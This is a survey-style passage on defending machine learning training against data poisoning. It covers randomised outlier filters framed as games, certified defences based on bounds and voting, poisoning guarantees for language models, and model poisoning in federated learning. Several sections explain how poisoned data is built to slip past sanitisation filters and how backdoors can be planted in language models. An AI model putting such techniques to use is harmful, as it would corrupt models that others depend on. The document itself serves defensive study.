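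Strict filtering sometimes does little harm to a model's performance. In *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025), removing the most unusual 10% of a dataset of web images and captions brought most backdoors below a 1% success rate and hardly affected performance on clean data. Web data contain many noisy examples that a model doesn't need. In other cases, filtering does more harm than the poison. In *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026), Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues studied models that predict a number instead of a class, and found that some defences left the model less accurate than no defence at all. They also call it unrealistic to assume that the defender knows what share of the data is poisoned, as most defences in that field do.

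### How a filter decides what to remove

A common type of filter measures how far each example is from the centre of its class. If emails are represented by word frequencies, the centre of the spam class is the average frequency of each word across all spam. The defender picks a radius and removes every example outside it.

Paudice, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2018) tested outlier filters in *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection*. The attacks then called "optimal" were designed against the learning algorithm alone, so they placed poisoned examples far from genuine ones, where a filter could easily find them. Mislabeling ordinary examples did less damage than these attacks to an unprotected classifier, but more once a filter was in place, because the mislabeled examples were much harder to detect. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break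 Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018) demonstrates that attackers can also design poison to get past a known filter.

Another approach is to reject any training example that makes the classifier worse. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues proposed this defense, called Reject On Negative Impact, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, which also introduced the dictionary attack. To test a new message, the defender trains one spam filter on 20 known messages and another on the same 20 plus the new one. Both filters then label 50 other messages. The defender repeats this five times with different samples and rejects the new message if it causes too many extra errors.

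Adding a dictionary-attack message made the filter misclassify at least 6.8 more legitimate messages on average, while adding an ordinary spam message caused at most 4.4 more errors. A cut-off between these numbers caught every attack message and rejected none of the 120 ordinary spam messages in the test. But the method couldn't detect focused attacks, because the 50 messages that the defender uses to count errors may include nothing like the targeted email.

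Rejecting messages this way also made the filter catch more spam but misclassify more legitimate mail. Huang and colleagues report that a filter trained on 1,000 messages correctly classified 98% of legitimate mail and 80% of spam. When the defender first removed the messages that the method rejected, the filter correctly classified 95% of legitimate mail and 87% of spam. The method is also slow, because the defender has to retrain the filter for every message.

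### The filtering game

Ou and Samavi (2019), in *Mixed Strategy Game Model Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, treat the choice of strictness as a game. The attacker has a fixed number of poisoned examples and decides how far from the centre to put each one. The defender chooses the radius of a distance filter. Neither player sees the other's choice. The attacker's payoff is

U = (damage from the poisoned examples inside the radius) + Γ(θ),

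where θ is the radius and Γ(θ) is the accuracy that the defender loses by discarding genuine examples. Poison does more damage the farther it is from the centre, and Γ rises as the radius shrinks.

The defender's payoff is −U, so the game is zero-sum, and every genuine example that the filter discards counts as a gain for the attacker. In the master's thesis *Game Theoretic Analysis of Defence Algorithms Against Data Poisoning Attack*, Ou (2020) defends this assumption by pointing out that a classifier with less genuine data depends more on the poison that got through. This makes sense if the attacker wants as many errors as possible, but an attacker who wants to plant a backdoor may gain nothing from making the classifier less accurate overall.

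If the defender always uses the same radius, the attacker's best reply is to put all the poison just inside it. The defender then does better with a slightly smaller radius, which removes all the poison but few genuine examples. The attacker moves the poison inward again, and so on. At some point the poison is so close to the centre that filtering it out would do more harm, through the loss of genuine examples, than leaving it in. The defender's best reply is then to drop the filter, which lets the attacker return to the most distant and damaging positions.

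This cycle stops only if there is a radius inside which poison does no damage, and that radius is exactly the one at which the defender no longer gains by tightening the filter. Ou and Samavi consider this very rare and conclude that an equilibrium with a fixed filter is "very unlikely to exist". They then prove that an equilibrium in mixed strategies always exists.

### A worked example

A simplified version has two filters and two places to put the poison. The loose filter costs the defender 1 percentage point of accuracy in lost genuine data, and the strict filter costs 4. "Far" poison lies just inside the loose filter's radius and lowers accuracy by 12 points if it gets through. "Near" poison lies just inside the strict filter's radius, so it always gets through, and lowers accuracy by 6 points. The defender's total losses are:

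| Defender's choice | Far poison | Near poison | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always loose | 1 + 12 = 13 | 1 + 6 = 7 | 13 |
| Always strict | 4 + 0 = 4 | 4 + 6 = 10 | 10 |
| Each half the time | 8.5 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

Choosing the filter at random limits the average loss to 8.5 points, compared with 10 for the best fixed filter. One half is the right probability because it leaves the attacker with nothing to gain by preferring one position to the other. Far poison does 12 points of damage but gets through only when the defender uses the loose filter, so on average it does 0.5 × 12 = 6 points, the same as near poison always does.

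Ou and Samavi prove a general version of this condition. The damage done by poison at a given radius, multiplied by the probability that the filter lets it through, must be the same for every radius that the defender sometimes uses. If poison at one radius did less expected damage than at another, the attacker would never use it. The defender could then loosen that filter and keep more genuine data at no risk.

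The harm from losing genuine data doesn't appear in this condition and only affects which filters are worth including. In the example, the defender should use each filter half the time whether the strict filter does 4 points of harm or 10, but should stop using the strict filter if it does more than 13.

To find the best mix, Ou and Samavi use an algorithm with four steps:

1. Start with a chosen number of filter radii.
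2. Calculate the probabilities that make all of them equally profitable for the attacker.
3. Add the damage from putting all the poison just inside the smallest radius, where it always gets through, to the average cost of the lost genuine data. In the example, this is 6 + 2.5 = 8.5.
4. Shift the radii slightly in the direction that lowers this total, and repeat until it stops falling.

The algorithm calculates only the defender's equilibrium strategy. In the example, the attacker would have to use far poison a quarter of the time to make the defender indifferent as well. But because the game is zero-sum, the defender's strategy alone guarantees the 8.5.

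### The test on spam

Ou and Samavi tested the method on Spambase, a public collection of 4,601 emails. They trained a support vector machine on 3,220 of these and tested it on the other 1,381. The attacker controlled 20% of the training data, far more than the 1% that was enough to ruin SpamBayes. Ou and Samavi described each filter by the share of the data it removes.

They first ran the attack against fixed filters of different strengths, with an attacker who knew the filter and put all the poison near its edge. They used the results to estimate the two curves the algorithm needs, which are the damage from poison at each radius and the harm from losing data. They then tested the mixes the algorithm produced. The 2019 paper shows the fixed filters' results only as a graph, but Ou's thesis gives the figure for the best filter.

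| Defence | Share of data removed (probability) | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Best fixed filter | 20% | 84.8% |
| Two filters | 5.8% (51.2%), 15.7% (48.8%) | 85.6% |
| Three filters | 5.8% (33.3%), 9.4% (33.3%), 16.3% (33.4%) | 86.1% |

Both mixes remove about 10.5% of the data on average, roughly half as much as the best fixed filter. Using four or five filters made little further difference.

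The improvements are 0.8 and 1.3 percentage points, or about 11 and 18 of the 1,381 test emails. Each accuracy figure has a standard error of about 0.9 points from the size of the test set alone, and Ou and Samavi report no repeated runs. The comparison may also favour the mixes, because the algorithm could choose any strength for them. The best fixed filters in Ou's thesis all remove 0%, 10%, 20% or 30%, which suggests that Ou tried fixed filters only in steps of 10 points. A fixed filter that removes 14%, for example, might do better than the one that removes 20%.

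### Do the probabilities fit an equilibrium?

The equal-profit condition provides a check on these mixes, because the probabilities determine how much damage poison must do at each radius. With two filters, poison at the edge of the 5.8% filter gets through 51.2% of the time, and poison at the edge of the 15.7% filter always gets through. For the two to be equally profitable, poison at the 15.7% edge must do 0.512 times as much damage as poison at the 5.8% edge.

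With three filters, poison at the three edges gets through 33.3%, 66.6% and 100% of the time, so the damage at those edges must be in the ratio 1 : 0.5 : 0.333.

| Edge of the filter that removes | Damage required by two-filter mix | Damage required by three-filter mix |
|---|---|---|
| 5.8% | 1 | 1 |
| 9.4% | – | 0.50 |
| 15.7% | 0.512 | – |
| 16.3% | – | 0.333 |

The model assumes that poison does less damage closer to the centre, so the two columns can't both be right. Poison at the 9.4% edge would do slightly less damage (0.50) than poison at the 15.7% edge (0.512), even though it is farther from the centre. That gap is small enough to come from an approximate calculation. The next change is harder to explain. Damage stays nearly level between the filters that remove 9.4% and 15.7%, then falls by a third, from 0.512 to 0.333, when the filter removes 16.3%.

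At least one of the mixes is therefore probably not an equilibrium. If the two-filter mix is an equilibrium and damage falls linearly between its two edges and a little beyond, poison at the 9.4% edge does 0.82 times as much damage as poison at the 5.8% edge. Against the three-filter mix, the attacker's expected profits at the three edges would then be 0.33, 0.55 and 0.48, so the attacker would put all the poison at the middle edge. To make the three edges equally profitable, the defender would have to use the filters with probabilities of about 48%, 10% and 41% instead of a third each.

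This also affects the accuracy figures. Ou and Samavi reasoned that an attacker does equally well by putting poison at any of the edges, in any combination, so they saw no need to search for the best attack. If the edges are not equally profitable, there may be a stronger attack than the one they tested, and the 86.1% accuracy could be too high. The experiment supports their claim that random mixes can beat the fixed filters they tried, but it doesn't show that these mixes are equilibria.

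Poison nearer the centre always gets through more often, so the damage that the probabilities require always decreases towards the centre. Any single mix therefore passes this check, and the conflict is visible only because the paper gives two mixes for the same data.

Ou and Samavi acknowledge that they estimated the damage and cost curves from the tests with fixed filters. They used only one dataset and describe their experimental results as preliminary. The payoff formula also adds the two kinds of loss as if they were independent. But if 20% of the data is poison and a filter removes half of the genuine examples and none of the poison, the poison's share rises to a third. Ou's thesis reports this effect on Spambase, where some very strict filters made the attack much more damaging.

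### Other filters

Ou's thesis applies the same game to three more filters:

- The loss filter trains a classifier on trusted data and removes examples that this classifier gets badly wrong.
- The PCA filter replaces the sphere around the centre with an ellipsoid, which is narrower in directions where genuine data vary little.
- Curie groups similar examples into clusters and removes those whose label differs from most of their cluster.

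Ou tested these and the distance filter on Spambase and on images of handwritten 1s and 7s. In the main tests, the defender started with a clean set of data and then received new data, some of it poisoned, over ten days. Starting with clean data prevents the attacker from moving the centre that the distance filter uses. Otherwise, the attacker could easily move it if the defender used a plain average, since moving 20% of a class by 10 units shifts its average by 2 units.

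The algorithm chose a fixed filter in four of the 11 combinations of filter, data and setting tested. It did so with the loss filter on both datasets, with Curie on the digits, and with the PCA filter on the digits in an additional test without clean starting data. It produced a random mix in six others, and in the last one, Curie on Spambase, no setting worked. Fixed filters are therefore not as rare a solution as the 2019 paper suggests. The loss filter made the attack almost harmless while removing 9% of genuine emails and 0.6% of genuine digits, so randomising could add little.

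In the tests with new data, Ou scored each defence by its accuracy minus 0.2 percentage points for every 1% of genuine data removed. The four cases where the algorithm chose a mix were:

| Filter and data | Accuracy: mix | Accuracy: fixed | Genuine data removed: mix | Genuine data removed: fixed | Reported score: mix | Reported score: fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance, Spambase | 82.7% | 83.5% | 0.89% | 8.7% | 82.6 | 81.8 |
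| Distance, digits | 92.8% | 91.5% | 10.6% | 0.02% | 91.8 | 91.5 |
| PCA, Spambase | 87.3% | 88.8% | 5.0% | 8.7% | 86.3 | 86.2 |
| PCA, digits | 98.9% | 99.5% | 14.6% | 19.9% | 96.0 | 95.5 |

The mixes score 0.1 to 0.8 points higher in all four cases but are less accurate in three. In those three, their advantage in score comes from keeping more genuine data, so it depends on the weight of 0.2, which Ou presents as the defender's choice.

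Two of the reported scores also don't match the other columns. For the distance filter on digits, the mix should score 92.8 − 0.2 × 10.6 = 90.7, not 91.8. For the PCA filter on Spambase, the fixed filter should score 88.8 − 0.2 × 8.7 = 87.1, not 86.2. With these corrections, the fixed filter scores higher than the mix in both comparisons. But the reported scores may be right if the error is instead in the figures for data removed.

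In the additional Spambase tests, which had no clean starting data, choosing a better type of filter improved accuracy more than randomising did. The best fixed PCA filter reached 88.3% accuracy, 3.5 points more than the best fixed distance filter. Mixing four PCA filters raised this to 88.8%.

Some attacks defeat a filter at any strength, so no mix of strengths can help. An attacker who knows that the defender uses Curie can place poisoned examples close together so that they form a separate cluster in which all the labels agree. Ou therefore left this attack out of the game.

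### What the attacker can find out

Ou treats the moves as simultaneous, even though the attacker adds the poison first, because the defender can't tell from the contaminated data where the poison is and the attacker can't foresee which radius the defender will choose. In game theory, moves count as simultaneous if neither player knows the other's choice, even if one happens earlier.

The defender may be able to learn more than this assumes. If a fifth of the data is poison and all of it lies at the same distance from the centre, a count of examples by distance would show an obvious peak. The attacker can avoid this by spreading the poison over several distances, and loses nothing if each distance gives the same payoff.

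It is also risky to assume that the attacker can't learn the filter. Huang and colleagues accepted that a secret random component could be valuable, but knew of no strong guarantees for it in security. *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (2022) similarly advises treating a defence's secrecy as an additional protection, not a substantial one. Some organisations publish the filters they use to clean training data, so an attacker can test poisoned examples on them in advance. An attacker may also be able to work out a private filter's strength if the defender uses the same filter every time they retrain the classifier.

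In crowdsensing, many people's phones report measurements such as sound levels, and a server combines them. Each phone adds random noise to its reports to protect its owner's privacy, and attackers can hide false reports in this noise. In *Defending Data Poisoning Attacks in DP-Based Crowdsensing*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2024) model a game in which the defender moves first, choosing a statistical test to identify malicious participants and deleting their reports. The defender chooses the test knowing that the attacker will see it and adapt. Both players' problems are NP-hard, so Zheng and colleagues look for a solution in which neither player can do better by making small changes to its strategy.

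Conitzer's result implies that a defender who picks filters at random in a zero-sum game can safely reveal the probabilities. *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (2026) proves the same for an intrusion detection game. In the worked example, the defender can announce that it picks each filter with probability one half and still limit the loss to 8.5 points.

As in the game with two detectors, the defender must keep the actual pick hidden. If the attacker knew the filter before adding the poison, the average loss would rise to (13 + 10)/2 = 11.5 points, more than the 10 from always using the strict filter. The pick is easier to hide in poisoning than in evasion, because a defender who trains a classifier once can wait until all the data are in before picking the filter, while an evading attacker can test disguised emails against a detector that is already running.

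Training only once also has a drawback, because 8.5 is an average loss and a defender who uses the loose filter against far poison loses 13. Ou argues that the game suits systems that retrain regularly, because the defender plays it many times and so has reason to care about the average. A company that trains one expensive model might prefer the strict filter, with which it never loses more than 10.

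### Related games and newer filters

No later study appears to have repeated the test of randomised filters on other data or against stronger attacks, but researchers have studied similar games in other settings. In *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025), the attacker chooses how much to distort sensor measurements and the defender chooses a threshold for discarding extreme ones. This game is also zero-sum with simultaneous moves, and the researchers find its equilibrium by simulation. *Interactive Trimming against Evasive Online Data Manipulation Attacks* (2024) examines repeated filtering of a stream of data. *MixTailor* (2022) randomises the rule for combining updates when many computers train a model together, because attackers eventually learn a fixed rule and adapt to it.

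In *Clean-label Poisoning Attack and Defense Game for Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks* (2026), the defender decides only whether to use a defence. Unlike in Ou and Samavi's game, attacking has a cost. Suppose an attack does damage worth 10 without the defence and 2 with it, attacking costs 4, and the defence costs 2. If the defender always used the defence, the attacker would stop attacking, and the defence would no longer be worth its cost. In equilibrium, the defender uses it 75% of the time, so the attacker's average gain from an attack is 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 2 = 4, which equals the cost of attacking. The attacker attacks 25% of the time, so the defence prevents an average loss of 0.25 × 8 = 2, which equals the cost of the defence.

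Ou and Samavi's special case, in which a fixed filter is an equilibrium, requires the attacker to keep sending poison that the filter removes. Otherwise the defender would have no reason to keep the filter. If sending this poison lowers the attacker's payoff even slightly, the attacker will stop, and the fixed filter will no longer be an equilibrium.

Most recent work on filters tries to find the poison more accurately instead of randomising. TraceGuard estimates how much data to remove, although its rules can miss small amounts of poison, underestimate large ones or discard a lot of clean data. Other filters compare the data with examples verified as clean. According to *SAGE* (2026), these methods assume anything from 100 verified images to 20% of the training data, and filters without verified examples tend to discard large amounts of clean data. The verified set must also be reliable.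 One method that uses 100 verified images performed worse than random selection when a single one of them was poisoned.

Attackers can respond by making poison look more like genuine data. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues designed attacks that balance damage against the risk of detection. Each poisoned example then does less damage, so the attacker needs more of them, which may be easy to supply if the data come from many devices with the same security flaw. These attacks got past existing defences even though the attacker didn't know which one the defender was using. The researchers' own filter, BayesClean, judges each example by the uncertainty of the model's prediction, and works without an estimate of how much of the data is poisoned. It did better than earlier defences when the attack was hard to detect and there was a lot of poison.

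Randomising the radius of a distance filter works only if poison has to be far from the centre to do much damage. Mislabelled copies of ordinary examples can be as close to the centre as genuine data, so a radius small enough to remove them also removes genuine examples.

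## Defences that hold against any poisoner within a budget

The randomised filters of Ou and Samavi depend on the defender accurately estimating how much damage poison does at each distance from the centre. A defender can instead try to prove a limit on the damage from every attack of a given size, without predicting where the poisoner will strike. Researchers call a defence with such a proof certified.

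The defender is still playing a game, and treats it as zero-sum. For each training method, the defender assumes the attacker will pick the most harmful poison the budget allows, then chooses the method with the least harmful worst case. As with the worst-case spam filters, the defender doesn't need to estimate the attacker's payoffs but usually gives up some accuracy. The guarantee holds only if the attacker stays within the budget.

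### An upper bound on the damage

Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, calculated such a limit for defenders who remove outliers and then train an ordinary classifier. The attacker adds poisoned examples equal to a share ε of the clean data. The defender fixes the filter in advance, so the poison can't move it. The argument has four steps:

1. The filter limits how large a loss any classifier *w* can have on an example that gets through.
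2. The total loss of *w* on the training data is therefore at most its clean loss plus ε times its largest loss on any permitted example.
3. Training picks the classifier with the lowest total loss on the data that arrive, so its total loss can't exceed this limit for any *w*.
4. Losses are never negative, so the trained classifier's loss on the clean examples alone can't exceed the limit either.

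Suppose one classifier has an average loss of 0.10 on clean data and at most 2 on permitted examples. With ε at 3%, its limit is 0.10 + 0.03 × 2 = 0.16. Another has a clean loss of 0.12 but at most 1 on permitted examples, so its limit is 0.15. Whatever poison arrives, the trained classifier's clean loss will be at most 0.15, because otherwise the second classifier would have had a lower total loss and training would have preferred it. The best bound comes from solving

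min over *w* of [clean loss of *w* + ε × max over permitted examples of the loss of *w*].

This formula lets the attacker choose the poison after seeing the classifier, although in reality the attacker must choose it before the classifier is trained. Moving second can only help the attacker, so the bound still holds. If the loss is convex, minimax duality means that the order doesn't affect the total loss, as in the game with two detectors. The same calculation then produces an attack. At each step, the attacker adds the permitted example with the highest loss, and the classifier adjusts slightly. The collected examples often did nearly as much damage as the bound allowed.

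The results varied widely between datasets. With 3% poison, a simple filter provably protected MNIST-1-7, a set of 13,007 handwritten 1s and 7s, and gave somewhat weaker protection to Dogfish, a set of 1,800 pictures of dogs and fish. But on IMDB, a set of 25,000 film reviews labelled positive or negative, the same share of poison raised the test error from 12% to 23%.

The bound assumes that the dataset is large enough for training and test losses to be close, and that removing genuine outliers hardly changes the classifier. The matching attack relies on a convex loss, which rules out most neural networks. It also matters that the poison cannot change the filter. When the defender calculated the class centres from the poisoned data, an attacker who added 30% poison raised the error on MNIST-1-7 by 39 percentage points. Calculating the bound requires clean data, so a designer can use it to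 compare filters before deployment, but not to check a dataset that may already contain poison.

### Poison that looks normal one example at a time

A year later, in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, the same researchers designed attacks that get past filters. They tested the attacks against five filters, each of which removed the most unusual 5% of each class, and counted an attack as successful only if it worked against all five. The filters measured an example's distance from the class centre, its distance along the line between the two centres, its distance to its nearest neighbours, how badly it fits a trained classifier, and how far it lies from the main directions in which the data vary.

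| Dataset | Error without poison | Error with 3% poison |
|---|---|---|
| Enron emails | 3% | 24% |
| IMDB reviews | 12% | 29% |
| Dogfish | 1% | 8% |
| MNIST-1-7 | 0.7% | almost unchanged |

The last column shows the strongest attack tested on each dataset against the filter that worked best. On Enron, 3% poisoning is only about 124 emails, and even 1% raised the error to 13%. These results are consistent with the earlier bound, which did not guarantee protection for Enron or IMDB.

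These attacks exploit the assumption that each poisoned example looks unusual on its own. That assumption is reasonable for independent errors, but an attacker can coordinate the examples. A filter that measures the distance to an example's five nearest neighbours will accept six identical copies of anything, because each copy has five neighbours at distance zero. Koh and colleagues proved that copies of just two examples, one per class, can achieve anything a more varied set can against a support vector machine or logistic regression, provided the filter is fixed and its permitted region is convex. The attacker can hide the duplication by adding a little random noise to the copies.

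To get past the filter that removes badly fitting examples, the attacker first chooses a bad classifier as a decoy, then looks for examples that fit the decoy well but the current classifier badly. Training on these examples pushes the classifier towards the decoy, and once it gets there, the poison no longer stands out. The 2017 attack did not use a decoy. It maximised the loss on clean and poisoned data together, so it tended to pick examples that no good classifier could fit, and the filter kept the error on Enron to 10%.

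The simulated attackers knew the clean data, the test set and the training method, which is more than most real attackers know. But when the defender trained the classifier in a way the attackers did not expect, the attacks still worked against every filter except the one based on fit.

Filtering aside, the damage is large because ordinary training minimises a loss that keeps rising as an example gets further onto the wrong side of the boundary, so a few extreme examples can outweigh many normal ones. Choosing the classifier with the fewest training errors would avoid this, but finding it generally takes too much computation. With that classifier, poison that made up a share ε of the data could add at most ε/(1 − ε) to the error rate on the clean training examples, or about 3 percentage points for 3% poison. On Enron, the attacks added 21 points to the test error.

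### Voting among separately trained models

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, limit the influence of each training example in another way:

1. A fixed rule assigns every example to one of *k* groups. For images, the rule adds up the pixel values, divides by *k* and uses the remainder.
2. The defender trains a separate classifier on each group.
3. All the classifiers vote on each new input, and the class with the most votes wins.

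The rule that assigns examples to groups must depend only on the example itself. If the defender dealt examples to the groups in turn, one insertion near the start would move every later example to a different group and could change every classifier. With Levine and Feizi's rule, inserting or deleting one example changes only one group, and so at most one vote.

Suppose 50 classifiers vote 30 to 20 that an email is spam. In the worst case, each inserted example flips one of the 30 votes, which cuts the lead by two. After four insertions the vote is 26 to 24, and a fifth makes it 25 to 25. The verdict therefore survives four insertions, or five if ties go to spam. In general, the number of insertions or deletions that a verdict is certain to survive is

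(votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up)/2, rounded down,

where the defender first subtracts one from the lead if the runner-up would win a tie. Altering an existing example counts as a deletion plus an insertion, because the altered version may land in a different group. The spam verdict is therefore safe against only two alterations.

The voting guarantee doesn't require a convex loss or any assumption about the distribution of the data. It also applies when the training data may already contain poison. If the vote is 30 to 20 and at most four of the training examples are poisoned additions, the verdict would have been the same without them. The 2017 bound can't provide this assurance because it limits the average loss, while voting gives a separate guarantee for each input. But the voting guarantee shows only that poison didn't change the verdict, which may still be wrong.

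Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the vote classifies correctly and would still classify correctly after any attack of a given size. The last column below shows the largest number of insertions or deletions at which certified accuracy is still about 50%.

| Data | Classifiers | Accuracy without attack | Insertions or deletions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
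| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
| Objects and animals (CIFAR-10) | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| Objects and animals (CIFAR-10) | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |
| German traffic signs | 50 | 89.2% | 20 |
| German traffic signs | 100 | 55.9% | 4 |

How much accuracy voting loses depends on how many examples a classifier needs. With 3,000 classifiers, each one learns from about 20 digits and is right only half the time, but the vote is still right 93% of the time. On CIFAR-10, voting is over 20 percentage points less accurate than a good network trained on all 50,000 images, which classifies more than 90% correctly. In return, half the test images are safe against changes to 0.018% of the data. Adding classifiers raises the highest possible guarantee, which is *k*/2 for *k* classifiers, but leaves each one with less data. With 250, individual classifiers were right only 35% of the time and the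 guarantee shrank.

The guarantee is much stronger if the attacker can change labels but not images. Each classifier can then learn general features from all the images and use only the labels in its own group. With 1,000 classifiers on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 89.0%, and certified accuracy stayed at or above 50% for up to 392 changed labels.

*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that voting also protects against backdoors. If the winning class has a large enough lead on an input that contains the trigger, the prediction is the same as it would have been without poison. The attack can then succeed only if the trigger would have fooled the unpoisoned classifiers.

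### Progress since 2020

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthened the guarantee by splitting the data into smaller pieces and combining them into overlapping groups. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposed that if accurate prediction takes *n* clean examples, a training set of *N* can tolerate at most on the order of *N*/*n* poisoned ones. For 50,000 images and a learner that needs 1,000, this is on the order of 50, and voting among 50 classifiers can already tolerate up to 25. The paper proved the conjecture in several cases but not in general. If it holds, voting is within a constant factor of the best possible defence, and large improvements would have to come from learners that need fewer examples.

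Voting was still the leading certified defence against general poisoning in April 2026, according to Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*. They improved the guarantee against changed labels by dropping the assumption that one changed label can always flip a classifier's vote. Suppose that each of the 30 classifiers voting for spam switches only if at least three labels are changed. If ties go against spam, the attacker has to flip five votes, which takes at least 15 changes. The verdict therefore survives any 14 changes, compared with four under the old assumption.

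In practice, some classifiers are easier to flip than others, and the attacker would choose the combination that requires the fewest changes to the training data. This is a version of the knapsack problem that the spammer faced in 2004, but here the defender can solve it quickly. On CIFAR-10, 10 classifiers with information about how easily each can be flipped had a median guarantee up to 26.5% larger than 1,000 classifiers without it. However, the exact calculation applies to an idealised network of infinite width and covers only changed labels.

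Other methods don't use voting. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025), for example, certifies the training process itself by bounding the parameters that training could reach with any poison in the budget. Such bounds tend to widen with every training step, and Mohgaonkar and colleagues report that they can become useless after a few steps, especially with more than two classes. The 2025 paper presents its approach as a complement to voting.

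Voting has spread to other kinds of data. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) applies it to networks of linked items, where one item's properties may depend on another's. The method assigns each link to a group using only the features of the two items the link connects, so changing one link still affects only one group.

### Guarantees for language models

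A language model writes one token at a time, and each token affects the ones after it, so a guarantee for a single token is not enough. Many changes to the output are harmless, such as a different opening word. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) separates two guarantees. Stability means that poison can't change the output at all, and validity means that it can't produce a particular harmful output.

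Suppose 20 models vote on the next token, with 12 votes for A, 6 for B and 2 for a harmful token C, and ties go to A. Flipping four votes from A to B makes B win. Making C win takes six flips from A to C, because five would leave A and C tied at seven votes each. The output is therefore stable against three poisoned examples and valid against five.

In their largest test, Ghitu and Wicker fine-tuned 500 copies of a 1-billion-parameter model to choose the right software tool for a request, each on a different 100 of the 50,000 training examples. In the median case, an attacker would have to poison at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to make the models call a different tool. They called the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the original model. Running all 500 in turn on one graphics processor raised the response time from 0.3 to 150 seconds, though running them in parallel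 would avoid this.

Free text was harder to protect. The researchers trained 20 copies of the same model on human judgements of which response is better. Against one poisoned example, the first token was provably stable for 95% of prompts, and the stable part of the response averaged six tokens. Against nine poisoned examples, these figures fell to 46% and half a token. A run-off vote between the leading tokens raised the 46% to 62%. To test validity, the researchers measured how many tokens of a specific unsafe response to each prompt the attacker provably couldn't produce. The average was about 21 tokens against one poisoned example and nine tokens against nine poisoned examples.

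These guarantees cover only fine-tuning. All the voting models start from the same pretrained model, so a backdoor planted in pretraining would reach all of them. Extending the method to pretraining would be very expensive. Souly and colleagues found that 250 documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor at every model size they tested, and a defender would need at least 500 separately pretrained models to withstand that many. If the text for their 13-billion-parameter model were split 500 ways, each share would be enough for a model of only about 26 million parameters, by the same rule of 20 tokens per parameter.

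### Does the defender still need a model of the attacker?

Models of an attacker's motives are often wrong and hard to check. Brückner and colleagues couldn't tell from their data how costly it was for spammers to change a message, and a leader in Conitzer's game who misjudges the follower can end up worse off than by not committing at all. A certified defender avoids both problems because the guarantee doesn't depend on the attacker's motives. It therefore also covers attackers with several aims, or aims that change after deployment.

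But the defender still has to choose a budget, which no proof can supply. An attacker who can add nine images to a training set can usually add ten. Setting a realistic budget requires knowing how attackers get data into the training set, how much money and effort that takes, and how much they would gain. The defender also has to know what the attacker can change, since the guarantee on CIFAR-10 was far larger when the attacker could change only labels.

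The likelihood of an attack also affects whether the guarantee is worth the lost accuracy, as it did for the Nash spam filter. The guarantee is easier to justify when voting lowers accuracy by only a few percentage points, as with handwritten digits, or when a single successful attack would be disastrous.

For language models, even a guaranteed defence can depend on knowing the attacker's aims. Stability requires no such knowledge but protects only a few tokens. Validity protects more, but the defender has to specify the harmful outputs in advance, and the guarantee doesn't cover any others.

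Modelling the attacker also helps show how cautious a guarantee is. A certificate gives an upper bound on the worst damage a poisoner can do, and an attack like the one Lu and colleagues designed gives a lower bound. Ghitu and Wicker ran an existing attack that poisoned 10% of the preference data, far more than a vote among 20 models can certify against. Where a single model was most vulnerable, the attack succeeded 49% of the time against that model but only 6% against the vote. Voting may therefore protect well beyond its certified budget, but this attack was not designed to defeat voting. The filters that Koh and colleagues broke had also stopped every earlier attack they tried.

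## Poisoning games in repeated and shared training

Many systems train continually. A fraud detector, for example, may receive new examples in rounds, with the defender filtering each batch before training on it. The attacker can see how well earlier poisoned examples worked and adjust the next batch, as in the slow poisoning of a traffic detector. The defender can adjust the filter in response.

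Federated learning lets many clients, such as phones or hospitals, train one model without pooling their data. In each round, a server sends the current model to some of the clients. Each client trains the model briefly on its own data and returns an update, a list of changes to the model's parameters. The server combines the updates into the next model. Twarakavi and Nadendla (2026), in *StratFL*, name Google's Gboard keyboard as a system that learns to predict text this way.

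The server never sees the clients' data, so a hostile client can make up an update without poisoning any data. Researchers call this model poisoning. Suppose nine honest clients each send an update of +1 for a parameter and a tenth client sends −9. The average is zero, so the parameter doesn't change. Robust aggregation rules limit this influence. The median of the ten updates, for example, is still 1. A trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values before averaging, and Krum keeps an update that is close to many others. FLTrust gives more weight to updates that resemble one the server calculates from a small trusted dataset.

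Clients see each new model but not how the server weighted their updates. The server may know even less about the clients. *Adaptive Federated Learning Defences via Trust-Aware Deep Q-Networks* (2025) points out that many systems use secure aggregation, which hides individual updates from the server to protect privacy. This makes most robust aggregation rules hard to apply, because they compare clients' updates.

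### A truce between attacker and defender

*Interactive Trimming against Evasive Online Data Manipulation Attacks* models a defender who removes all data beyond a chosen percentile in every round, and an attacker who knows the previous round's threshold. Suppose a loose filter costs the defender 1 in lost genuine data and a strict one costs 8. Mild poison does damage worth 2 and harmful poison does 12, but the strict filter removes both. The payoffs, with the defender's first, are:

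| | Mild poison | Harmful poison |
|---|---|---|
| Loose filter | −3, 2 | −13, 12 |
| Strict filter | −8, 0 | −8, 0 |

In a single round, the attacker risks nothing by choosing harmful poison, so the defender filters strictly and gets −8 while the attacker gets 0. Both would do better with the loose filter and mild poison. This bargain is possible because losing genuine examples hurts the defender without helping the attacker. It is impossible in Ou and Samavi's game, where every lost genuine example counts as a gain for the attacker.

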